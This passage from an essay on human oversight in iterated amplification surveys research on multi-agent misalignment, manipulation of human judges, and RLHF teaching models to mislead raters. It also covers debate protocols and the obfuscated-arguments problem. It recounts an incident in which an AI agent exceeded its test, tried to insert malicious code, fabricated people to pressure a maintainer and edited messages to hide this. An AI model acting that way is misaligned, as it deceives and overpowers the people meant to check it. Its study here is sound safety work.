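A message can also do harm by spreading between workers. Suppose each worker who falls for a bad argument passes it on to ten others. If 5% of recipients fall for it, each case leads to half a new case on average, and the argument dies out after about two cases in total. If 20% fall for it, each case leads to two more on average, and the twentieth wave contains about a million. The number of cases tends to grow if more than 10% of recipients fall for the argument. Because the workers are copies with the same weaknesses, the percentage who fall for a given argument could easily be close to 0% or 100%.

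Christiano was concerned about a subtler version of this problem. In a large group, messages and habits that workers tend to pass on will become more common, whether or not they help the user. Over many exchanges, this selection could produce patterns that steer the group towards an outcome nobody chose. The random rewording that protects against a magic phrase might make this worse, because it keeps producing new variants for selection to act on.

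He thought applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups as well as to individuals could probably solve the problem, but he said he found it complicated and confusing and lacked the tools to analyse it. Limiting how many times workers can forward a message would slow the spread, but it would also slow useful discoveries, which need to travel through the group too.

### Harmless questions that add up to a search

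Even without an attacker or a contagious idea, a group can start optimising for something its members would not want. This could happen through Christiano's pair of questions about the user's values. Langlois thought it would also happen through an even more ordinary pair, "What is the outcome of this action?" and "How good is this outcome?" Anybody comparing transit plans would ask both. If the group asks them about a million plans and keeps the one it rates best, it has carried out a search, and the winner may be a plan whose outcome H badly misjudges.

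Langlois doubted that anyone could write down the rules H would have to follow to avoid this. Christiano thought a sufficiently paranoid person might manage it, but he expected the method to work mainly because he expected a better theory of which kinds of optimisation make a system incorrigible.

Forbidding searches would not be a good solution. It would reduce the risk of harmful optimisation, but the amplified team would fall behind other AI systems. When Dai asked how amplification could match other systems' creativity, Christiano answered that the team could run the same kind of search those systems use. He said the difficult part was doing so without introducing harmful optimisation.

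Yudkowsky made the more general objection that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole without some further assumption. He compared the scheme to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who speaks only English follows instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols, and the room gives sensible replies in Chinese. If the room can understand Chinese when the person doesn't, it can also have aims that the person doesn't share. Similarly, good people operating the parts of a Turing machine would not make its program good. Even if they were free to write a different symbol whenever they liked, they wouldn't know when to.

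In his view, a person's good intentions can only affect what that person understands. He asked how workers who live for one day, long enough to learn algebra, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks. If they succeeded without understanding the method, they couldn't tell whether the group was using it for good or evil. He also expected that a much smarter system trained to win such people's approval would hack them.

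Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that this would put the project "back to square one". He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far people can break down intellectual work, and he hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results.

Yudkowsky seems right that sound workers are not enough, and Christiano didn't claim they were. Christiano also required that combining the workers not introduce harmful optimisation. This condition is reasonable, but no one in the discussion could say precisely which processes it rules out. Langlois's attack makes the condition harder to meet, because an input can introduce the harmful process even after the designers have built a good system.

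Experiments with teams of AI models provide some evidence on how alignment carries over from single models to teams. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single models and to teams of the same model. Ten tasks asked for business advice in situations modelled on cases where US regulators had taken action against a company. The other two were software projects, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. On a seven-point ethics scale for the advice tasks, they scored 2.92 points lower than single models, or 2.27 points lower with refusals excluded. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

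The transcripts contain failures much like those that worried Yudkowsky. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without mentioning any. When some agents objected, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation despite having developed a more balanced method itself. Shen and colleagues found that adding more review alone did not close the gap.

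These teams differ from Christiano's in important ways. Their members had job titles and business targets, and the researchers chose tasks that set profit against ethics. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also cautions that no study of this kind has shown that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so some of the gap could come from flaws that each model already had and that teamwork brought out.

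The results for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, partly fit that explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap on the advice tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05, and the gap on the sepsis task almost disappeared. On the news task, the newer model behaved better both alone and in teams, but the gap between working alone and working in teams stayed the same size. The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone.

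## How easily can people be steered in experiments?

Researchers have tested how far an attacker can push people's choices and opinions, mostly with paid volunteers who had no special preparation. H would be selected, briefed and given time to think, so these results don't measure H's security. They are still useful because they show which kinds of pressure work on ordinary people and roughly how large the effects are, while the argument until now has rested mostly on thought experiments.

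### An adversary that practised on a model

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, rehearsed attacks on a model of human players before trying them on volunteers in simple games. Their method has four steps:

1. People play a game under normal conditions while the researchers record every choice.
2. A small neural network, the learner model, trains on these records to predict a player's next choice from what has happened so far.
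3. The researchers freeze the learner model and train a second network, the adversary, against it. The adversary decides what the learner model sees or wins, and scores points when the learner model does what the researchers want.
4. The adversary plays against new people. The learner model follows each person's choices, which gives the adversary a running summary of what that person has experienced.

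Training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too long. In the first game, it could train against the learner model for as many as 900,000 steps.

In that game, people chose repeatedly between two squares and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't reward the target every time. The learner model had trained on 484 earlier players. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

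The adversary did this by controlling which rewards people found. It put rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to look there. In one simulated game, the player tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go back to the target. The adversary put a reward on the other square just after the player had left it.

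The second game tested self-control. Over 350 turns, players had to press the space bar for a common shape and hold back for a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the turns. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about how the individual player was doing. It placed more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make errors. The 139 people who faced this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. Dezfouli and colleagues excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so these figures describe fairly attentive players.

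The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any amount of it with a partner. The investment tripled, and the partner decided how much to pay back. The adversary played the partner, and one version was trained to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and paid nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments.

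A second version was trained to leave both sides with equal earnings. If a person invested ten units, for example, it would return about a third of the resulting 30, so that both ended the round with 20. In a test with 155 people, it narrowed the gap in earnings between the two sides. The same method can therefore steer people towards a fair outcome or an unfair one, depending on what the designers reward.

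These games differ greatly from reading a report about a transit system. All three attacks also rely on something that develops over time, whether a history of rewards, growing tiredness, or trust built up over several rounds. A worker who starts every question in the same fresh state has no such history to exploit, which is a reason for Christiano's rule of keeping an unchanged copy of each worker. A person who oversees a system for a whole afternoon would be much less protected.

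The learner model's small size is more worrying. It had no more than ten units, but it was accurate enough to train an adversary that worked on new people. The adversary got the model to make the target choice 76% of the time, and real people 70% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the drop may be because these people differed from those whose data trained the model. Iterated amplification would deliberately produce a far more accurate model of one particular person, so an adversary trained on a stolen copy might lose much less of its effect on that person.

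The attacks worked well only on the kind of player they were built for. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. This adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73% of the time, but got the learner model of people to choose it only 58% of the time. The adversary built for people got Q-learning to choose the target only 55% of the time. Keeping models of H secret might therefore be a useful defence, unless a simpler trick works just as well.

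### A simple pattern worked about as well

A simpler trick did exist for the first game. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their entry in an international competition that used the same game. Each participant made 100 choices, and each algorithm again had to assign 25 rewards to each side. The organisers recruited 3,521 participants and paired each with one algorithm.

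Shani-Narkiss and colleagues wrote an algorithm based on the idea that people like regular patterns, rather than training an adversary. It gave rewards on the target side at regular intervals. As long as the participant stayed there, the intervals slowly lengthened, and each small change gave the participant a new pattern to discover. If the participant tried the other side, the pattern stopped and resumed only when they returned. Two versions of this algorithm took the top two places, and their 262 participants chose the target 69.8% of the time.

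This is almost the same as the 70% from the trained adversary. The participants were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests this weakness was easy to find. A good guess about human nature was enough, without a model of the players or hundreds of thousands of practice steps. An attack of this kind, like a confidence trick, can be easy for a person to devise even if its query complexity is high.

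The players' choices were also reasonable. They rarely tried the other side and often found nothing when they did, so in their experience the target really was better. Nobody lied to them about any single reward, but the algorithm controlled which evidence they found. An overseer who reads evidence selected by an AI system is in a similar position. They can reason well about that evidence and still reach the conclusion the system was steering them toward. The natural remedy is to explore more. Players against this algorithm who divided their choices fairly evenly earned about 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

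Voting would make a bias like this worse, because a majority vote amplifies any error that each copy is more likely than not to make. If each copy of H independently has a 70% chance of preferring an attacker's favoured option, a majority vote among 101 copies will choose that option more than 99.99% of the time.

The two sides in the game offered the same number of rewards, so participants had no strong reason to resist being steered towards one. People are harder to steer when they have a strong reason to prefer one option. If H has good grounds for thinking that one tunnel design will flood, a preference for regular patterns is unlikely to outweigh them. But an attacker can look for decisions where the options seem about equally good, and a large project contains many of these.

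### Pictures that mislead machines and people

Wei Dai compares human values to image classifiers, and people are, to a small extent, vulnerable to the same altered images as machines. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) reports that changes designed with neural networks influence how people classify an image, although they affect machines far more. The paper also warns against relying on intuition and self-reflection, without formal experiments, to decide what people can perceive.

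Results of this kind depend on the answers people can choose from. In one experiment from *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), a network had confidently labelled an image containing a bright orange curve as a volcano. If the other options had nothing to do with orange curves, people might pick "volcano" only because it was the least bad answer. Participants therefore chose between a lighter, a missile, a table lamp and a volcano, all of which share that feature.

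An overseer who reads only text would never see such images. They are still relevant because an attack developed on a machine had some effect on people, even though the machine was not built to model any particular person. The effect was small, which fits the view that slight changes to an input affect human judgment less than a classifier's. But it is little evidence of how people respond to arguments, which don't have to look like anything harmless.

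### How far one conversation can move people

Text conversation is much closer to H's working conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of human and AI persuaders so far, covering four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The policy conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something neutral.

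The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four of these debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people compared with the neutral chat, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
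|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

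Christiano's claim was about human attackers, so the middle column bears on it most directly. Some of the world's best debaters, arguing issues they had picked, moved the average person by less than ten points, which is hardly reliable exploitation. On the other hand, these were short conversations between strangers. Of the people who began by opposing the policy, 24% to 34% ended up supporting it, depending on the group of human persuaders, compared with 48% for the AI systems.

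The policies were matters of opinion, so some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. It is more troubling that they could barely tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones, and about as likely to leave people feeling they had learned a lot.

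The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54 words. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims very closely predicted how persuasive each group was. Hackenburg and colleagues then made an AI system write messages of about 55 words and wait 92 seconds before sending each one. Its claims fell to about 12 per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

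This is probably the best experimental evidence for limiting how much an overseer reads. The limit removed the AI systems' entire advantage over human persuaders, even though it was very loose compared with Christiano's small pieces, since a conversation could still run to several hundred words. But the AI systems remained as persuasive as coached debaters, who moved people by almost ten points. The experiment also changed message length and speed together, so we can't tell whether H would be equally protected by reading long messages slowly.

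Briefing H on the subject might help less than one would hope. The AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew relatively much. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how far an expert would have moved. Even the better-informed participants were members of the public whose knowledge was self-rated, or measured in a similar way, and H might know much more.

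Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for elections, but much less so for an overseer. A training process would record H's judgment straight after the conversation, and the model would keep learning from that judgment even after H had changed their mind.

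In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI system increased them by 21.3 pence. So the influence extends to actions, at least when an action costs little money and most people would approve of it.

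Developers can also make a model more persuasive on purpose. In an earlier set of experiments with 76,977 participants and 19 models, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Adapting arguments to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. Where training and instructions made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. An AI system could therefore come to tell H false things simply because its training rewarded persuasion.

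### A hidden aim matters more than manipulative language

In a public debate, people can at least see that the other side wants something. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistants whose aims were hidden. They gave 233 participants imaginary decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant, and rated them again. One assistant tried to help them, a second had a secret instruction to push a harmful option, and a third had the same instruction and a list of psychological tactics.

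In the purchasing decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. With the helpful assistant, the rate was 28% according to the results section and 36% according to the abstract. In the personal conflicts, the rate was about 42% with either manipulative assistant and 13% with the helpful one. The psychological tactics made no difference to how often people switched.

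The tactics made the assistant's hidden motive slightly easier to notice. In the purchasing decisions, 29% of people who met the assistant with the tactics said unprompted that it seemed to have a motive of its own, compared with 13% of those who met the assistant with only a secret aim. Most people still called both assistants helpful.

Google DeepMind found something similar in a larger test of its model Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with the model, which had a hidden goal, and others read cards that argued for one side. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it only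 the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its messages when the researchers asked it to, and in 8.8% when they didn't. The two conditions usually had similar effects on people. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with a lower chance of persuading someone, but casting doubt on people's surroundings and maligning other groups were associated with a higher chance. These correlations don't show that the techniques caused the differences, since the model may have used fear and guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

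The model's influence depended heavily on the topic. Talking to the model changed people's investment decisions more than reading the cards did, and made them more willing to stake a small bonus on their choice. On public policy, it changed opinions and made people more willing to sign a petition, but it had no significant effect on donations. On supplements, it had little effect beyond that of the cards, and when the model had only a goal, it was worse than the cards at strengthening the views of people who already leaned its way. Results in India also differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures. A test of H on one kind of question may therefore be weak evidence of how H would do on another.

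Both studies cast doubt on the precaution of telling H to stop whenever a message looks manipulative. This instruction would help H catch a clumsy attacker who threatens or flatters, but it would help much less against a polite, well-informed assistant that leaves out a crucial fact. H would do better to assume that any helper might have a hidden aim and to ask what a helper with the opposite aim would have said.

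The figures from Sabour and colleagues probably overstate how often such an assistant would mislead H. The products were imaginary, so participants could not look them up, and a bad choice had no consequences for them. But an overseer who sees only one small piece of a problem would be in nearly the same position, because they could look things up only by asking other copies, which may have received the same slanted account.

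### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to manipulate someone who was actually responsible for checking its work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and some of their safeguards switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and acted against real people or organisations. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

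In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. A human maintainer had to approve any change, so the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people, and used them to pressure one of the maintainers to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer still refused, and AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

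The maintainer is closer to the overseer in Christiano's scheme than anyone in the persuasion experiments. The maintainer worked through text, had a job to do, knew what bad code looks like and had a simple way to say no. The agent could invent supporters, but it couldn't change what the code did, and the maintainer could still inspect the code. An overseer who has to judge a transit plan has nothing as reliable to check.

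This is still a single case, and one failed attempt doesn't show how often such attempts would fail. The agent was trying to solve a puzzle and had no special training in persuasion, and AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed that the people were real. AISI also wrote that in several of the incidents the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### What would change with a briefed overseer and a stronger attacker

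Nobody in these experiments turned against the people they were working for. Participants changed an opinion, picked one square too often or chose the wrong imaginary product while still trying to do the task properly. None of this was a successful attack by Christiano's 2018 definition, in which an attack makes someone stop cooperating. The maintainer, the only person an attacker pushed to do something plainly harmful, refused. If the starting human only has to be hard to turn into a saboteur, the experiments give little reason to think that people fail that requirement.

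The results are less reassuring under the wider definition from 2016, which also counts serious mistakes made in good faith. Suppose H scores transit plans from 0 to 100, and the best plan deserves 80 while a worse one deserves 70. If the worse plan comes with a pitch that adds 13 points, roughly the average effect of the AI systems in the 2026 experiments, it scores 83 and beats the best plan. This can happen without H believing anything outrageous. A system trained on H's scores would learn to write such pitches.

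H would have several advantages over the participants, who were members of the public. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would not volunteer for such conversations may respond differently. Briefing H, giving H extra time, and asking one copy to argue against another's recommendation might each shrink the 13 points considerably. The experiments didn't measure by how much, because participants who talked to an AI system usually heard only from that system.

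The attackers were also far weaker than those the finished system would have to withstand. The persuaders had one conversation with each person and could not rehearse on a copy of them. Dezfouli and colleagues did let their adversary rehearse, but only for games in which it controlled little more than coloured shapes and a few cents. An attacker with a good model of H could rehearse complete arguments in the same way, and the average effect of a first attempt is weak evidence of how well an argument selected like this would work.

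The low stakes in these studies make the results harder to interpret. People may think less carefully about an imaginary purchase or a £1 bonus than about a decision that matters to them, in which case the studies exaggerate how easily people can be steered. But H would make thousands of small judgments that seem unimportant at the time, and someone who answers similar questions all day may give each one no more thought than these participants did.

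Even without a model of H, an attacker might be able to try again. The agent in AISI's test considered returning under a new identity after people challenged it. A maintainer who has just rejected a strange request will probably look harder at the next. But a fresh copy of H wouldn't remember the first request, so the rule that stops an attacker from wearing H down would also stop H from becoming suspicious.

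## Do human judges hold up when AI systems are trained or argue to win their approval?

An overseer has a narrower job than the people in most persuasion experiments. H reads an answer and decides whether it is right, or which of two answers is better. Researchers have tested people in this role on questions with known answers, so they could count how often a judge approved a false answer. In some tests they first trained an AI system to win approval, and in others people or AI systems argued openly for one side.

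### How training finds what raters wrongly approve

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developers then adjust the original model over many rounds to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They use the reward model's scores in place of human ratings because people could not rate every answer produced during training.

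Correctness affects this process only through the ratings. Suppose H approves 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the model is right half the time. H then approves 65% of its answers. If the model learns to be right 74% of the time, approval rises to 77%. Approval also rises to 77% if the model stays right half the time but learns to write wrong answers that H approves 64% of the time. RLHF rewards the two changes equally, and on questions the model can't answer correctly, it can raise its score only by making its wrong answers more convincing.

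In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how much training for human approval leads models to mislead their judges. They cite earlier findings that people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long, so the human ratings used in training were likely to contain mistakes that a model could learn to exploit.

The experiment had a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own. Raters in both tasks earned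 more for correct judgments. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written each answer.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding a program for passing the two simplest tests available.

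| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after RLHF | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

RLHF hardly improved the models' correctness, but overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. With the task-specific reward, raters in the reading task did worse than they would have by guessing.

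The raters' comments help to explain why. Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, and some included invented statistics or carefully selected quotations. Wrong programs became harder to read and passed all three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas the original model's usually failed the first one. The raters put in at least as much effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on both versions of the reading model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

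Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. So the problem seems to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

The models were small even for 2024, and the programming reward deliberately imitated a hurried rater, so it isn't very surprising that the model learned to mislead hurried raters. The reading result is harder to dismiss, because the task-specific reward model was trained on judgments people made without a time limit. But the raters whom the trained model misled had only three minutes, and a well-briefed H with an afternoon might have caught many of those mistakes. None of these raters turned against anyone, though many behaved badly by Christiano's wider definition from 2016.

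### Unsure judges and newer models

Judges seem most vulnerable to false arguments when they start out unsure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares how persuasively AI assistants argue for true and false answers. The assistants were equally persuasive for both when people had little confidence in their own answer. They were less successful at arguing for a falsehood when someone was already confident of the truth.

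Few participants had this protection. They gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong, so they were confidently right only about 12% of the time. An overseer is in much the same position, because designers need help from AI mainly on questions where H doesn't already know the answer. In one experiment, arguing for the truth also helped AI assistants less than it helped human persuaders. The paper suggests that the advantage of truth may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive.

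Some of the older, more encouraging results may also have depended on what the judges knew. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods appeared to help people check a model's answers, and found that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve, but the human biases that Recchia and colleagues blame for systematic errors in judgment remain.

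Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect similar trouble when AI agents do alignment research and people review it. They give four reasons why errors would be harder to catch than in human research:

- optimisation concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to notice;
- the mistakes may not look like human mistakes;
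- some of the arguments may be beyond what people can evaluate;
- agents that share weights and training data may make the same errors.

This is an argument, not a measurement, but the programming task was a small example of the first reason. Wrong programs that failed the simple tests got no reward, so training favoured mistakes that simple tests don't catch.

### Giving the judge two opposing advisers

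*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to help the judge. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, then a person decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so H only has to recognise an error after an opponent points it out, rather than find it alone.

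*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 19 people, most of them members of New York University's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only the arguments and short quotations that software had checked against the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues ran both versions again with the AI model GPT-4 as debater or adviser.

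Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same collection. All their debaters were AI models. In the debates shown to human judges, GPT-4-Turbo generated 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. They also asked people to answer without any help.

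| Experiment | Who argued | Judges' accuracy with debate | With a single adviser | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |

Debate gave judges a clear advantage in two of the three comparisons. GPT-4 seems to be the exception because it was bad at deceiving judges. When it argued for the wrong answer as a single adviser, judges still chose correctly 87% of the time, whereas dishonest human advisers deceived them in 40% of cases. So judges' 80% accuracy with a single GPT-4 adviser is weak evidence of how they would do with a more skilful one.

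Khan and colleagues studied the effect of skill more directly by comparing debaters of different strengths. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. Extra skill helped debaters arguing for the right answer more than those arguing for the wrong one, while the reverse was true for single advisers. But AI models did the judging in these comparisons, and human judges saw only the most persuasive debaters. Figures from Michael and colleagues suggest the same pattern for human judges, since replacing GPT-4 with skilled human debaters raised accuracy in debates and lowered it with a single adviser.

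Khan and colleagues also found that letting judges ask questions during a debate did not affect their accuracy, although judges can use questions to steer the debate towards what puzzles them most.

Michael and colleagues examined every session in which a judge evaluating human experts made a mistake. In 52% of the mistaken sessions with a single adviser, the judge failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In the mistaken debates, the honest debater left out important evidence 46% of the time, the judge overlooked a clear argument 38% of the time, and the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition the judge held 29% of the time. A session could have several faults. In a quarter of the mistaken debates, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

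Better instructions could prevent debates from ending too hastily. Judges' false intuitions are more worrying for security, because a debater trained over many debates could learn which ones are common.

Judges might also protect themselves by declining to decide when they are unsure. Khan and colleagues found that discarding judgments made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. But in the earlier experiment, judges of human debates who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

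These experiments put little pressure on the judge. Keeping the most persuasive of 16 arguments applies four bits of selection, far less than the 27 or so that Christiano thought a well-briefed person could withstand. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed winning strategies for the dishonest side. The checked quotations also gave honest debaters verified evidence to cite. Without them, Khan and colleagues expect that a dishonest debater could make up a different story that the judge couldn't expose.

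### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a difficulty that arises even if the judge never makes a mistake, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. In their experiments, people debated physics questions before human judges. The debaters broke each argument into smaller claims, and the judge decided only one of those claims at the end. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find.

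Suppose a debater defends a bad tunnel design with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is false. The honest opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is false. If H checks 20 steps at random, the chance of finding the false one is 2%. A sound argument would always pass this check and the bad one passes it 98% of the time, so if H starts at even odds and finds no error, H should be only about 50.5% confident that the argument is sound.

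For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a 600-digit number is prime because it has no prime factors below a certain size and none above it. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, so at least one of these statements must be false. But the test doesn't reveal the number's factors, and to say which statement is false, the opponent would have to find one, which nobody knows how to do for numbers that large.

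Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could produce something similar for all the physics questions they studied. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The claim has to sound like something an honest debater would use and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. After many repetitions, a debater who started with a wrong answer has many plausible false claims to build on, mixed in with true ones.

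Honest arguments can be just as long, so H can't reject an argument for its length. An expert often has good reason to be 90% confident of something but can't write out a case that a layperson could check step by step, because the confidence comes from experience. Dai thought this same kind of unspoken knowledge would be lost when workers see only small pieces of a problem.

The difficulty affects iterated amplification too. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that amplification and debate could check an argument of any size, as long as a person could understand each step. They concluded that we may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw or robust enough to survive many flaws, and that many important decisions lack such an argument. A more secure H wouldn't help, since H already judges every step correctly and still approves the bad tunnel. Researchers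 are still working around the problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) lists it among debate's known limitations and develops protocols that use one model instead of two opponents.

### Winning without finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes different rules for the debaters. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into parts. An estimator, Bob, says how likely each part is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that part until the remaining question is small enough for H to decide. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly.

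Suppose one of the ten parts of Alice's argument is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob rates each part 90% likely to be true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, he is off by at most one point, and her reward shrinks accordingly. Bob can therefore do well against a dishonest Alice without finding the flaw, and he doesn't need much more computation than she does.

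An honest Alice has to meet an extra condition, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. Her argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. In their example, two thirds of the published studies on a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. Even if a quarter of those favourable studies are flawed, half of all the studies still support the drug, and the claim has ρ = 4. A conclusion that fails if any one of ten parts fails has ρ = 10.

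The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal depends strongly on stability. It grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of levels of splitting. With six levels, that is about 4,000 debates for ρ = 4 and a million for ρ = 10.

If Alice can produce only unstable arguments for a true claim, Bob can defeat her and the system rejects the claim. That makes the protocol less useful, but its protection against false claims doesn't depend on stability. A revised version of the paper came out in July 2026 because the original definition of stability had caused an error in the main theorem.

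### What the theorems assume about the human

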